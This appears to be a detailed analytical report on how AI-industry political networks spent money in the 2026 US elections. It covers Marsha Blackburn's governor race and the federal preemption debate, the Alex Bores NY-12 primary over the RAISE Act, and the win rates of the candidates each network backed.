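Blackburn released a full discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) called the 291-page text the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed. The draft would repeal Section 230, which protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and it kept the federal evaluation programme. But her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*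 (2026), no longer listed the protocols for frontier developers or the override of state laws on catastrophic risk.

Two days later the White House published its own framework, under which states could not regulate AI development. Blackburn's draft would restrict states much less. On child safety, for example, it would override a state law only if that law directly conflicted with the federal one, and states could still give minors more protection, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

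### The June negotiations

Although Blackburn had stopped the moratorium, by June she was leading talks with the White House on a package that combined preemption of state AI laws with online safety bills, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The package was to include the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on age checks in app stores, and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas. Accounts of what the states would give up varied widely. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* described a three-year block on state AI regulation. According to MLex (2026), Blackburn said on 17 June that states could still regulate AI in many areas. She listed children's online safety, creators' intellectual property, AI's effects on electricity rates and jobs, and political bias in AI training.

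Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that White House staff had discussed broader terms with child-safety groups. Those terms would have overridden state laws on age verification and parental consent for social media. A White House official told her that the administration had taken no position on the proposals.

A general three-year block would have failed Public First Action's test. None of the three bills deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of frontier models, so states would have lost their laws on those risks without a comparable replacement. Blackburn's version comes closer to passing because it did not list catastrophic risk among the subjects states could not regulate. It could still have weakened state protections for children, the issue on which Public First Action had advertised her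 record.

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption should reach no further than the protections a federal bill provides, but that some White House staff wanted much more. The dispute was still unresolved when the campaign season began. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*, a statement from Blackburn's office. But in late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity costs.

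### The February advertisement

Public First Action announced its advertising for Blackburn on 12 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its first donation. The nonprofit paid for the ads itself. Birnbaum reported that the group spent a six-figure sum but did not give an exact amount at the launch. The group has not said whether it used any of Anthropic's restricted gift.

The campaign praised Blackburn's work on children's online safety, and the group also promoted her proposed national AI framework. Child safety was a sensible subject for a Republican audience and a more familiar one than frontier models, which few voters would have known about. A later Cygnal poll for the American Principles Project, a conservative group, found that 83 per cent of Americans supported age verification in app stores.

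The issue advertisement praised Blackburn's record without asking Tennesseans to vote for her. It still gave voters a favourable message about a candidate for governor, and Birnbaum said its purpose was to support her.

"Endorsed", the word used in one log of AI political spending, is probably too strong. An endorsement publicly urges voters to choose a particular candidate. Public First Action could legally have made one, but it is not known to have urged voters to choose Blackburn over her Republican rivals. Rozen wrote that the group was "backing" her, which is a fair description of paid praise during a campaign, though "promoting" would be more exact.

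The network has no publicly known later spending on Blackburn, but the main trackers of AI spending do not cover Tennessee's state records. The group's July advertisements for Republicans featured four other politicians, although Blackburn's primary was weeks away and her lead was shrinking.

### A narrowing primary

Blackburn's main opponents for the Republican nomination were John Rose, a member of the US House, and Monty Fritts, a state representative. In a VictoryPhones poll taken a few days before the February advertisement, she had 61 per cent, Rose 8 per cent and Fritts 5 per cent. Her support was still above 55 per cent in polls in March and April.

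Blackburn's lead narrowed over the summer, from 15 and 31 points in two polls at the end of June to four points in one in late July. She won the primary on 6 August with 311,392 votes, or 43.6 per cent, while Rose received 33 per cent and Fritts 23.5 per cent. Tennessee holds no runoff in these primaries, so she did not need a majority. Raw Story's *MAGA senator teases plot to cut out governor* (2026) also put her share at about 43 per cent.

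### The closest governor's race in 130 years

In November Blackburn faced the Democrat Jerri Green, a member of the Memphis City Council, and 13 independents. David Hatley, a conservative businessman who paid for his own campaign, was the strongest independent. The table compares the result with Tennessee's Senate election on the same day.

| Office | Republican | Democrat | Leading independent |
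|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Marsha Blackburn, 957,136 (45.5%) | Jerri Green, 902,953 (43.0%) | David Hatley, 195,564 (9.3%) |
| Senate | Bill Hagerty, 1,138,901 (55.1%) | Marquita Bradshaw, 887,622 (42.9%) | None above 3% |

The figures for governor are the Tennessee Secretary of State's final unofficial totals, as given in The Duck's *ELECTION RESULTS* (2026). They replace the rounder numbers in election-night reports, which put Hatley at about 10 per cent.

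Blackburn won by 54,183 votes, or 2.6 percentage points. It was the closest election for governor in Tennessee in 130 years, according to *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026). Her predecessor, Bill Lee, had won by 32 points in 2022, and she had taken almost 64 per cent of the vote in her 2024 Senate race.

A national swing to the Democrats explains part of that decline, but Hagerty won by 12 points among the same voters on the same day. The two Democrats received nearly identical shares, but Blackburn finished about 182,000 votes behind Hagerty, close to the number Hatley received. The simplest explanation is that many conservatives voted for Hagerty but chose Hatley over Blackburn, although statewide totals cannot show how individuals split their votes.

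AI safeguards do not appear to have been a major theme of Blackburn's campaign. She and her supporters spent nearly $10 million attacking Hatley over past convictions for bank fraud, according to *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (Bacallao, 2026). Hatley criticised her for accepting money from outside the state. Blackburn's best-known advertisement showed her smashing fortune cookies in defiance of China, according to *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (Bacallao, 2026).

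### What the support could have changed

The February advertisement is very unlikely to have decided either election. Blackburn was more than 50 points ahead of Rose when Public First Action announced it, so she needed little help. The primary became competitive several months later, when the group was praising other Republicans.

Blackburn's general election margin was small enough to raise the question of whether the advertisement decided the result. To do so, it would have had to win over at least 27,000 people who would otherwise have voted for Green, or bring out twice as many who would otherwise have stayed at home. Those voters would also have had to remember its message through nine months of other campaigning. Even if the group spent close to $1 million, that was about a tenth of what Blackburn's side spent on attacking Hatley alone.

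The timing makes more sense as an attempt to influence policy. In February, Blackburn was still a senator, her AI framework was eight weeks old, and she had not yet published a full draft. Praising her could reward her for stopping the moratorium and show other Republicans that they might receive similar help. No public evidence shows that the praise affected the terms she later sought from the White House.

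### What she can do as governor

Tennessee's governor can propose AI legislation, sign or veto bills, and set rules for how state agencies use AI. Governor Bill Lee, for example, signed the ELVIS Act. The veto is fairly weak because a simple majority of each legislative chamber can override it. Tennessee's Supreme Court, not the governor, appoints the state's attorney general.

Federal law could narrow those powers. If Congress passed Blackburn's December plan, Tennessee could no longer regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The White House framework is broader, but it would still let states decide where companies build data centres, how state government uses AI and how to enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children.

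Political pressure may restrict Blackburn sooner than any new law. The Trump administration has pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. But opposing the White House on this issue did not end the career of Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill that it stopped. He later defeated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Blackburn has more influence in Washington than a state legislator and could use it to defend Tennessee's laws or to discourage new ones.

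### What the Senate loses

Blackburn must resign from the Senate before she takes office as governor. In *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, Motycka expects her to do so moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027. Waiting until then would let her appoint her own successor instead of leaving the choice to Lee. According to Skinner's *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026), the appointee would serve until the November 2028 election.

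John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that Blackburn would probably choose someone loyal who shared her ideology. Public First Action can infer little from this about the successor's position on AI, because Republicans who agree on most issues disagree about preemption. A new senator would also lack Blackburn's experience of negotiating on technology.

In 2026 Blackburn chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was its senior Democrat, as their joint letter in *Blackburn, Klobuchar Sound the Alarm on Meta Removing Ads* (2026) shows. Klobuchar also won a governor's race in November, so the subcommittee will lose both of its leaders.

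Blackburn's departure from the Senate is not entirely a loss for opponents of preemption. She stopped the moratorium in 2025, but a year later she was the White House's main partner in seeking a deal to override state laws. By September, senators had also begun work on another bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe AI models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the next Congress takes up that proposal, Blackburn's appointee will have a vote on it in her place.

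## Alex Bores and the New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000. The two AI networks had spent about $23 million on opposite sides of the race, and the Public First network put more than half of its candidate spending for the year into it. Lasher had co-sponsored the AI safety law that made Bores a target.

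### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores has represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, including at the data company Palantir. In a June article for The Nation, Bores (2026) described himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State.

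Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, making New York the second state, after California, to regulate developers of frontier models. As amended, the law mainly requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

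Bores called the RAISE Act "the strongest AI-safety law in the country", though it is only slightly stronger than California's. Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York still has a stricter reporting deadline than California, which generally allows 15 days.

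Leading the Future opposed the law. Josh Vlasto, who works with the network, said Bores wanted to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

### From early attacks to a late surge

Bores entered the race in October 2025, after the district's longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, announced his retirement. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal that supporters posted online before the election, quotes his campaign as saying that Leading the Future had pledged $10 million to defeat him.

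In December, Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement attacking Bores, and in late January it spent $326,000 on another. By 19 February, it had spent $1.1 million against him. Bloomberg Government reported that day that Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, had spent its first $450,000 supporting him, about two months after the attacks began. By about 10 March, the totals were $1.95 million against him and roughly $600,000 for him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

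The balance of spending reversed in June. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $3 million on Bores by the end of May and nearly $11 million by the day before the primary. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* shows that most of the money came from Public First Action, which gave the PAC nearly $10 million between April and June. Leading the Future gave Think Big $10 million in the same period, though not all of it was for New York.

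*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) puts the final totals at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. The second figure could be as low as $13 million if some filings are duplicates, but $15 million fits the PAC's accounts better. Transformer lists $20.07 million in total spending by 30 September. About $3.5 million of that went to the PAC's other races, and an advertising firm had refunded about $1 million. That leaves about $15.6 million for Bores and the PAC's running costs. If only $13 million was spent on Bores, running costs were about $2.6 million, which is a lot for a committee that mainly buys advertising.

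### Other money in the race

Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, and Guardrails Alliance also supported Bores. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million in combined spending by the Public First network and Larsen's group. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety. Both figures include the network's $15 million, so the other groups spent about $3 million to $4 million.

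The $27 million in Rogelberg's headline combines $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Calling the spending a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI is a simplification, because Anthropic restricted its gifts and the OpenAI money came from the company's president and his wife.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, contributed $10 million to help Lasher, Rogelberg reported. Outside spending was therefore close to even, with $18 million to $19 million helping Bores and about $18 million either attacking him or helping his main rival. The candidates' own campaigns had raised much less by 3 June, with $3.7 million for Bores and $2.6 million for Lasher.

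### Palantir, billionaires and a robotic voice

Think Big's early advertisements were about immigration, not AI. In one, the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that," as Wright reported for CNN. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, is very unpopular among Manhattan Democrats. Another accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by building and selling technology for the agency.

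Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the claims false and defamatory and demanding that it stop. City & State found that Palantir had a contract with ICE while Bores worked there. Bores said he never worked on that contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department project. He also said he left over Palantir's work with ICE, although the controversy had begun well before his departure. This evidence supports the claim that he worked for a company that served ICE, but not the claim that he built the agency's technology himself.

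The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was reportedly one of its backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. Think Big's ad used a second line of attack, calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. An ad supporting Bores featured a robotic voice claiming to be an AI super PAC built to destroy him with money from Trump's megadonors. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

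The money spent on Bores's behalf helped him politically, but it also made Think Big's new charge easier to believe. Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, also accused him of depending on cryptocurrency money.

### What the polls found

Most of the published polls came from groups that wanted a particular candidate to win or lose. The table gives the percentages for the four leading candidates, who included Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump.

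| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Paid for by | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Public First Action | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
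| 9–13 March | Hart Research | Bores's campaign | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | Bores's campaign | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| 12–14 May | GQR | Conway's campaign | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 20, including other candidates |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | Not stated | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
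| 16–17 May | Emerson College | PIX11, a television station | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |

In late February, Bores's support ranged from 11 to 20 per cent depending on who paid for the poll. Brad Carson told Transformer that Bores was leading despite nearly $2 million in attacks, but Public First Action's poll showed Bores ahead by only one point. Leading the Future's poll from the same week put him 12 points behind Schlossberg.

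The Emerson College Polling survey is the most useful of the ten because its sponsor had no candidate in the race. It put Lasher two points ahead, within its 4.8-point margin of error. Men preferred Bores by 27 per cent to 19, and women preferred Lasher by 24 to 15.

Lasher had a clearer lead among older voters. Siena College surveyed 416 likely voters aged 50 and over between 27 May and 1 June for AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Lasher had 32 per cent, Bores had 21 per cent, and 21 per cent were undecided (AARP, 2026).

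Lasher won the primary with 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9 per cent). Schlossberg received 10.9 per cent, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7.2 per cent and Conway 6.1 per cent. The Public First network had spent about $400 for every vote Bores received. Lasher won the seat in November.

### Whether the industry beat a regulator

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. His campaign said the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's message was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry would become a target. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act might well take that message from Bores's loss, whatever caused it.

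The evidence that the attacks caused the defeat is weak. Bores's share of the combined support for himself and Lasher barely changed, from 48 per cent in the Emerson poll to 47 per cent in the vote on 23 June. In between, the Public First network spent at least $10 million and Think Big was also advertising. The poll's margin of error could hide a shift of several points, but nothing in these figures suggests that the industry's spending turned a lead into a defeat.

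Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. He told Axios that "they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Another possible explanation is that the network had little reason to celebrate the election of another supporter of AI regulation.

### Whether the attacks helped him

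Calvin also argued that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes a surge in his popularity after the super PAC targeted him, and calls the outcome a draw. Bores had encouraged this view from the start, thanking the super PAC in November 2025 for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

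The polls only partly support this account. All of those in the table were taken after the attacks began. The only one that shows Bores in single digits is Leading the Future's own poll from February, when the advertisements had been running for about two months.

Comparing polls by the same firm removes some of the differences between sponsors. In GQR's surveys, Bores rose from 11 per cent to 26 between early March and mid-May, but Lasher rose almost as much, from 11 to 23. In Hart's surveys, Bores gained two points and Lasher six. Lasher made these gains without being the industry's target, so part of Bores's rise probably came from voters learning about two little-known legislators and losing interest in Schlossberg.

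The attacks may have helped Bores more by attracting allies. They made him the best-known opponent of the AI industry running for Congress, which gave the Public First network and Larsen a strong reason to spend on him. Without that attention, he would probably have received much less than $15 million from the network, whose typical candidate got under $1 million.

### A winner who agreed with him

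Lasher's victory did not give Leading the Future an ally. Axios reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children. Bores could not think of a policy disagreement with Lasher when a New Yorker reporter asked him to name one.

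Supporters of AI regulation were therefore likely to gain a favorable vote in Congress whichever man won. This weakens the case for the Public First network's spending, because if the two men would vote alike, $15 million could have made only a small difference to policy even if Bores had won.

The network lost a legislator likely to make AI his main subject. Lasher campaigned on his experience in Democratic politics and on issues such as housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Co-sponsoring a bill also takes much less work than writing one and negotiating its passage. Kovacevich said the network wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Lasher may prove to be one, but the network could not claim credit for electing him.

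### Nadler, Bloomberg and the Upper West Side

Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Hochul and Bloomberg also supported him. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes him as a longtime member of New York's Democratic establishment.

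Local support may explain the voting pattern. Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, where he and Nadler both had their political base. He also did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represents in the Assembly. Bores was strongest in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

Nadler's endorsement did not immediately raise Lasher's poll numbers. In Leading the Future's surveys, he had 8 per cent around the time of the endorsement and 6 per cent two weeks later. But prediction markets already had him well ahead in early March, according to Transformer, when most polls showed him behind and the two AI networks had spent less than $3 million. Bettors evidently expected, correctly, that his local advantages would matter later.

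Bores also had local supporters, including the city's main teachers' union and Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades. The effect of endorsements is also hard to separate from that of Bloomberg's $10 million, which paid to tell voters about Lasher. Still, local support accounts for the geography of the vote, Lasher's lead among older people and the markets' early confidence, none of which the explanations centred on AI account for.

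### Why the two campaigns are hard to separate

The $15 million from the Public First network was not enough to elect Bores, but it may still have won him votes, because Think Big was spending against him at the same time. If the network's advertisements won Bores 5,000 votes and Think Big's lost him 5,000, the count would have been the same as if neither had persuaded anyone.

Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. With a margin that small, either network could have decided the race if the other had stayed out, and so could Bloomberg. Measuring each one's effect would require interviewing the same voters before and after they saw particular advertisements, or comparing similar districts where only one side advertised. The published polls did neither, and no other race in 2026 had such heavy spending from both networks on opposite sides.

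## How the other backed candidates fared

The Public First network's super PACs supported 13 candidates. Alex Bores lost his primary, and the other 12 won their nominations. Eight of those 12 won or very probably won in November, and the other four, all Republicans, lost.

The table covers those 12 candidates, along with Manny Rutinel, whose opponent the network opposed, and Scott Wiener, whom it helped indirectly.

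| Candidate | Seat | Primary | November | Type of seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | House, North Carolina 4th | Won; led by just over 1,000 votes before a recount | Very likely won | Safe Democratic |
| Colin Allred (D) | House, Texas 33rd | Won a runoff against Julie Johnson | Very likely won | Safe Democratic |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | House, Ohio 7th | Won | Won | Contested, Republican-held |
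| Bob Brooks (D) | House, Pennsylvania 7th | Won | Won | Contested, Republican-held |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Senate, Nebraska | Won | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% | Contested, Republican-held |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Senate, Oklahoma | Won | Very likely won | Safe Republican |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | House, Utah 3rd | Won against Phil Lyman | Very likely won | Safe Republican |
| John Cowan (R) | House, Georgia 11th | Won a runoff | Very likely won | Safe Republican |
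| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | House, Texas 35th | Won a runoff | Lost to Johnny Garcia | Contested, on a map favouring Republicans |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | House, Texas 9th | Won a runoff against Briscoe Cain | Lost | Contested, on a map favouring Republicans |
| Rhett Marques (R) | House, Alabama 2nd | Won | Lost to Shomari Figures | Contested, on a map favouring Republicans |
| Scott Singer (R) | House, Florida 25th | Won against Daniel Franzese | Lost to Jared Moskowitz, 46.4% to 51.5% | Contested, with a Democratic incumbent |
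| Manny Rutinel (D) | House, Colorado 8th | Won | Won against Gabe Evans | Contested, Republican-held |
| Scott Wiener (D) | House, California 11th | Advanced | Won | Safe Democratic |

The percentages for Ricketts and Singer come from Sataua, who published them the morning after the election, so later counting may have changed them slightly.

Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, classifies a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning towards one side. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the Ricketts, Marques and Rutinel races as competitive. Sataua also classified Singer's race as competitive, and Brooks's district had been very close in 2024. Ohio's 7th and Texas's 9th are harder to classify because both leaned Republican and then elected Democrats. The table lists them as contested partly because of those results, which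 makes the network's record in safe seats look slightly better than it would if they were classified by expectations before the election.

### The primaries and runoffs

Foushee came closest to losing. Two days after North Carolina's primary on 3 March, she led Nida Allam by just over 1,000 votes and faced a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Axios thought the network's $1.6 million had probably helped her. A narrow lead was enough because a North Carolina candidate needs only just over 30 per cent of the vote to avoid a runoff.

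In the Texas primaries on the same day, none of the network's three candidates, De La Cruz, Mealer and Allred, won the required majority, so all three went to runoffs on 26 May. Axios therefore described the network's opening night as "mixed", but all three won their runoffs. Mealer beat Cain, whom the network had also spent money to oppose. Allred's victory was more unusual because he beat Johnson, a sitting member of Congress.

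Ricketts, Poindexter and Brooks won their primaries in the spring. In June, Cowan won his runoff in Georgia and Maloy beat Lyman in Utah. CNBC reported in early July that every candidate Public First Action's network had supported except Bores had won, so Hern must have won Oklahoma's Republican nomination in June without needing the August runoff.

Marques and Singer won their nominations after CNBC's count. Singer beat Franzese in Florida's August primary.

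These results took the network's primary record to 12 wins in 13 attempts. By CNBC's count, its rival Leading the Future had supported 26 candidates in completed primaries, and all but Jesse Jackson Jr. had won. A high primary win rate was therefore not specific to candidates who favoured AI safeguards.

### Four Republican losses in November

Three of the four losing Republicans ran in newly redrawn districts that favoured their party. Texas Republicans had redrawn the 35th District, around San Antonio, to elect a Republican. By October, a shift towards the Democrats among Latino voters had made the district competitive, according to *San Antonio U.S. House race puts Latino voters’ power on display* (Birenbaum, 2026). De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran endorsed by Trump, lost to Garcia, a sheriff's deputy who called himself an "old school" Democrat, according to *Democrat Johnny Garcia wins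 election to U.S. House* (Associated Press, 2026).

Texas Republicans also drew Mealer's district to elect a Republican, but she lost as well. In both districts, the network had helped choose the Republican nominee for a seat the party expected to gain.

Marques lost to Figures, the Democratic incumbent in Alabama's 2nd District. White noted that the cryptocurrency industry had helped elect Figures in 2024 but spent more than $200,000 in 2026 to oppose him and support Marques.

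Singer lost to Moskowitz, another Democratic incumbent, by about five percentage points. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent about $260,000 supporting Moskowitz, according to Sataua. The two AI networks had therefore backed opposing nominees, though on a much smaller scale than in the Bores primary, and Leading the Future's candidate won again.

### Wins in contested seats

Of the network's five Republicans in contested races, only Ricketts won. He beat the independent Dan Osborn by 6.6 points in what White called an "unexpectedly challenging contest". The Public First network had supported him only in the primary. In the general election, the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times as much as the Public First network spent on Ricketts all year.

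Poindexter, Brooks and Rutinel won seats that Republicans had held. Gage lists the three and Wiener as winners for the network, and says its Democrats won while its Republicans "mostly lost".

Rutinel's victory over Evans, the incumbent, is the clearest general election success in the network's filings because the network spent money directly opposing Evans. Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. White attributed the win to the "AI safety" side of the industry and said the other AI super PACs probably did not see it as a shared victory.

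White counted 12 competitive races involving crypto or AI money that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side those industries favoured had lost nine, and she listed only two, Nebraska and Colorado, as clear wins. The Public First network had spent on the winning side in both, so its record in the 12 races was better than the industries' combined record, although it also lost in Alabama.

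### Five candidates in safe seats

Foushee, Allred, Hern, Maloy and Cowan very likely won, mainly because of where they ran. Foushee won about 72 per cent of the vote in 2024. Allred's Dallas district was one of the few that Republicans left heavily Democratic when they redrew Texas's House districts, and Democrats won more than half of the state's total House vote in 2026. Hern, Maloy and Cowan ran in strongly Republican areas.

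That leaves some doubt about the Republican results, because Democrats won some unlikely races in 2026, including the Senate race in Kansas. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found ten days after the election that the crypto and AI super PACs had not lost any race their side was certain to win. And Gage's list of losing Republicans from the Public First network names only De La Cruz, Mealer, Marques and Singer.

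White's finding is strong evidence, but it does not give each candidate's result. A chart in her article lists four races in which crypto-backed favourites in safe or likely seats won their primaries and then lost in November. Those races involved crypto money, but they show that winning the primary did not guarantee a favourite the seat.

### Politicians praised in issue advertisements

Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action praised in the spring, won re-election. Forecasters had rated his district solidly Democratic, according to Tech Influence Watch. The network reported no candidate spending on him, so he is not in the table.

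The same applies to Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds, whom the group praised in July. Gage does not count any of them among the network's wins or losses.

Donalds's race would be particularly hard to count as a win or loss for AI safeguards because both networks helped him. Still, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a Politico report that Public First's advertisements mentioned his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, which is a policy reason for supporting him.

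The July project may have helped other politicians too. Jenkins describes it as a plan to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, three times the number in the first advertisements. A list of everyone the group praised could therefore be much longer than a list of everyone in its super PACs' filings, and would include politicians who were not on the ballot, such as Josh Hawley.

### Win rates by party and type of seat

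The next table includes only candidates the super PACs directly supported. It lists Bores in the primary column and counts the five safe-seat candidates as winners.

| Group | Primaries | November, all seats | November, contested seats | November, safe seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Republicans | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

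Backed Republicans won every primary but only half of their general elections, while backed Democrats lost the network's most expensive primary but won every general election. The numbers are small, especially for Democrats in contested seats, who had two wins, or three counting Rutinel.

The network's candidates won 67 per cent of their races overall, but 43 per cent when safe seats are excluded. White describes a larger effect from safe seats at Fairshake, which reported winning 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

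Safe seats accounted for five of the Public First network's 12 general election candidates, or 42 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent of the races White classified for Fairshake. The network's 67 per cent win rate in November is therefore less inflated than Fairshake's 92 per cent, though still well above the network's rate in contested seats.

Which seats count as safe also depends on the date of the ratings. When the network supported De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques in their primaries, the new maps made it reasonable to expect the Republican nominee to win in November. Ricketts's seat would also have looked fairly safe in February. If those four seats are counted as safe, the network's record in safe seats falls from five wins in five to six in nine, and only Poindexter, Brooks and Singer remain in the contested group, with two wins in three.

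### Why the published tallies differ

Sataua's tally for Fortune covers the most competitive races, so it shows how AI-backed candidates did when they could realistically have lost. It cannot be used to calculate the network's overall win rate because it leaves out candidates such as Hern and Foushee.

Later summaries sometimes omitted that condition. Stan, citing Fortune, reported that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and explained that this came from a tally of the closest races. But the article's introductory summary said only that most of them lost. For the Public First network, that is true of contested seats, where four of five Republicans lost. Across all seats, half of its Republicans very likely won.

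Gage relied on Fortune and Semafor for the network's results, which may explain why her summary has the same problem. She names Ricketts as the exception among the Republicans and does not mention Hern, Maloy or Cowan. She also leaves Foushee and Allred out of her list of winning Democrats. Her conclusion that the Democrats did better is right, but "mostly lost" is too strong for the Republicans.

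Gage cites TechCrunch's report that Leading the Future, the rival network, lost the three competitive general elections it chose, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. She treats Moskowitz's victory in Florida separately. Sataua put that race among the most competitive, which would mean Leading the Future won one of four competitive races.

Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The losses Gage describes partly support that claim, but the Republicans that Public First's network backed did almost as badly in contested seats.

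### Ten winners among 17 candidates

Bloomberg counted 10 winners among 17 congressional candidates (59 per cent). The winners were probably the eight candidates in the table whom the super PACs supported directly, plus Rutinel and Wiener. This fits the conclusion that all five safe-seat candidates won.

The total of 17 is harder to match, because those ten winners and the five known losers, including Bores, make only 15. Bloomberg may have added Franzese and Cain, the two Republicans the network opposed in primaries. Both lost, which would give ten winners and seven losers. But the network wanted them to lose, and counting their defeats as successes would change the result to 12 of 17, or 71 per cent.

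The table shows how the choice of rule changes the rate.

| What counts as a success | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A supported candidate won a nomination | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| A general election candidate won, including Rutinel and Wiener | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| A directly supported general election candidate won | 8 of 12 | 67% |
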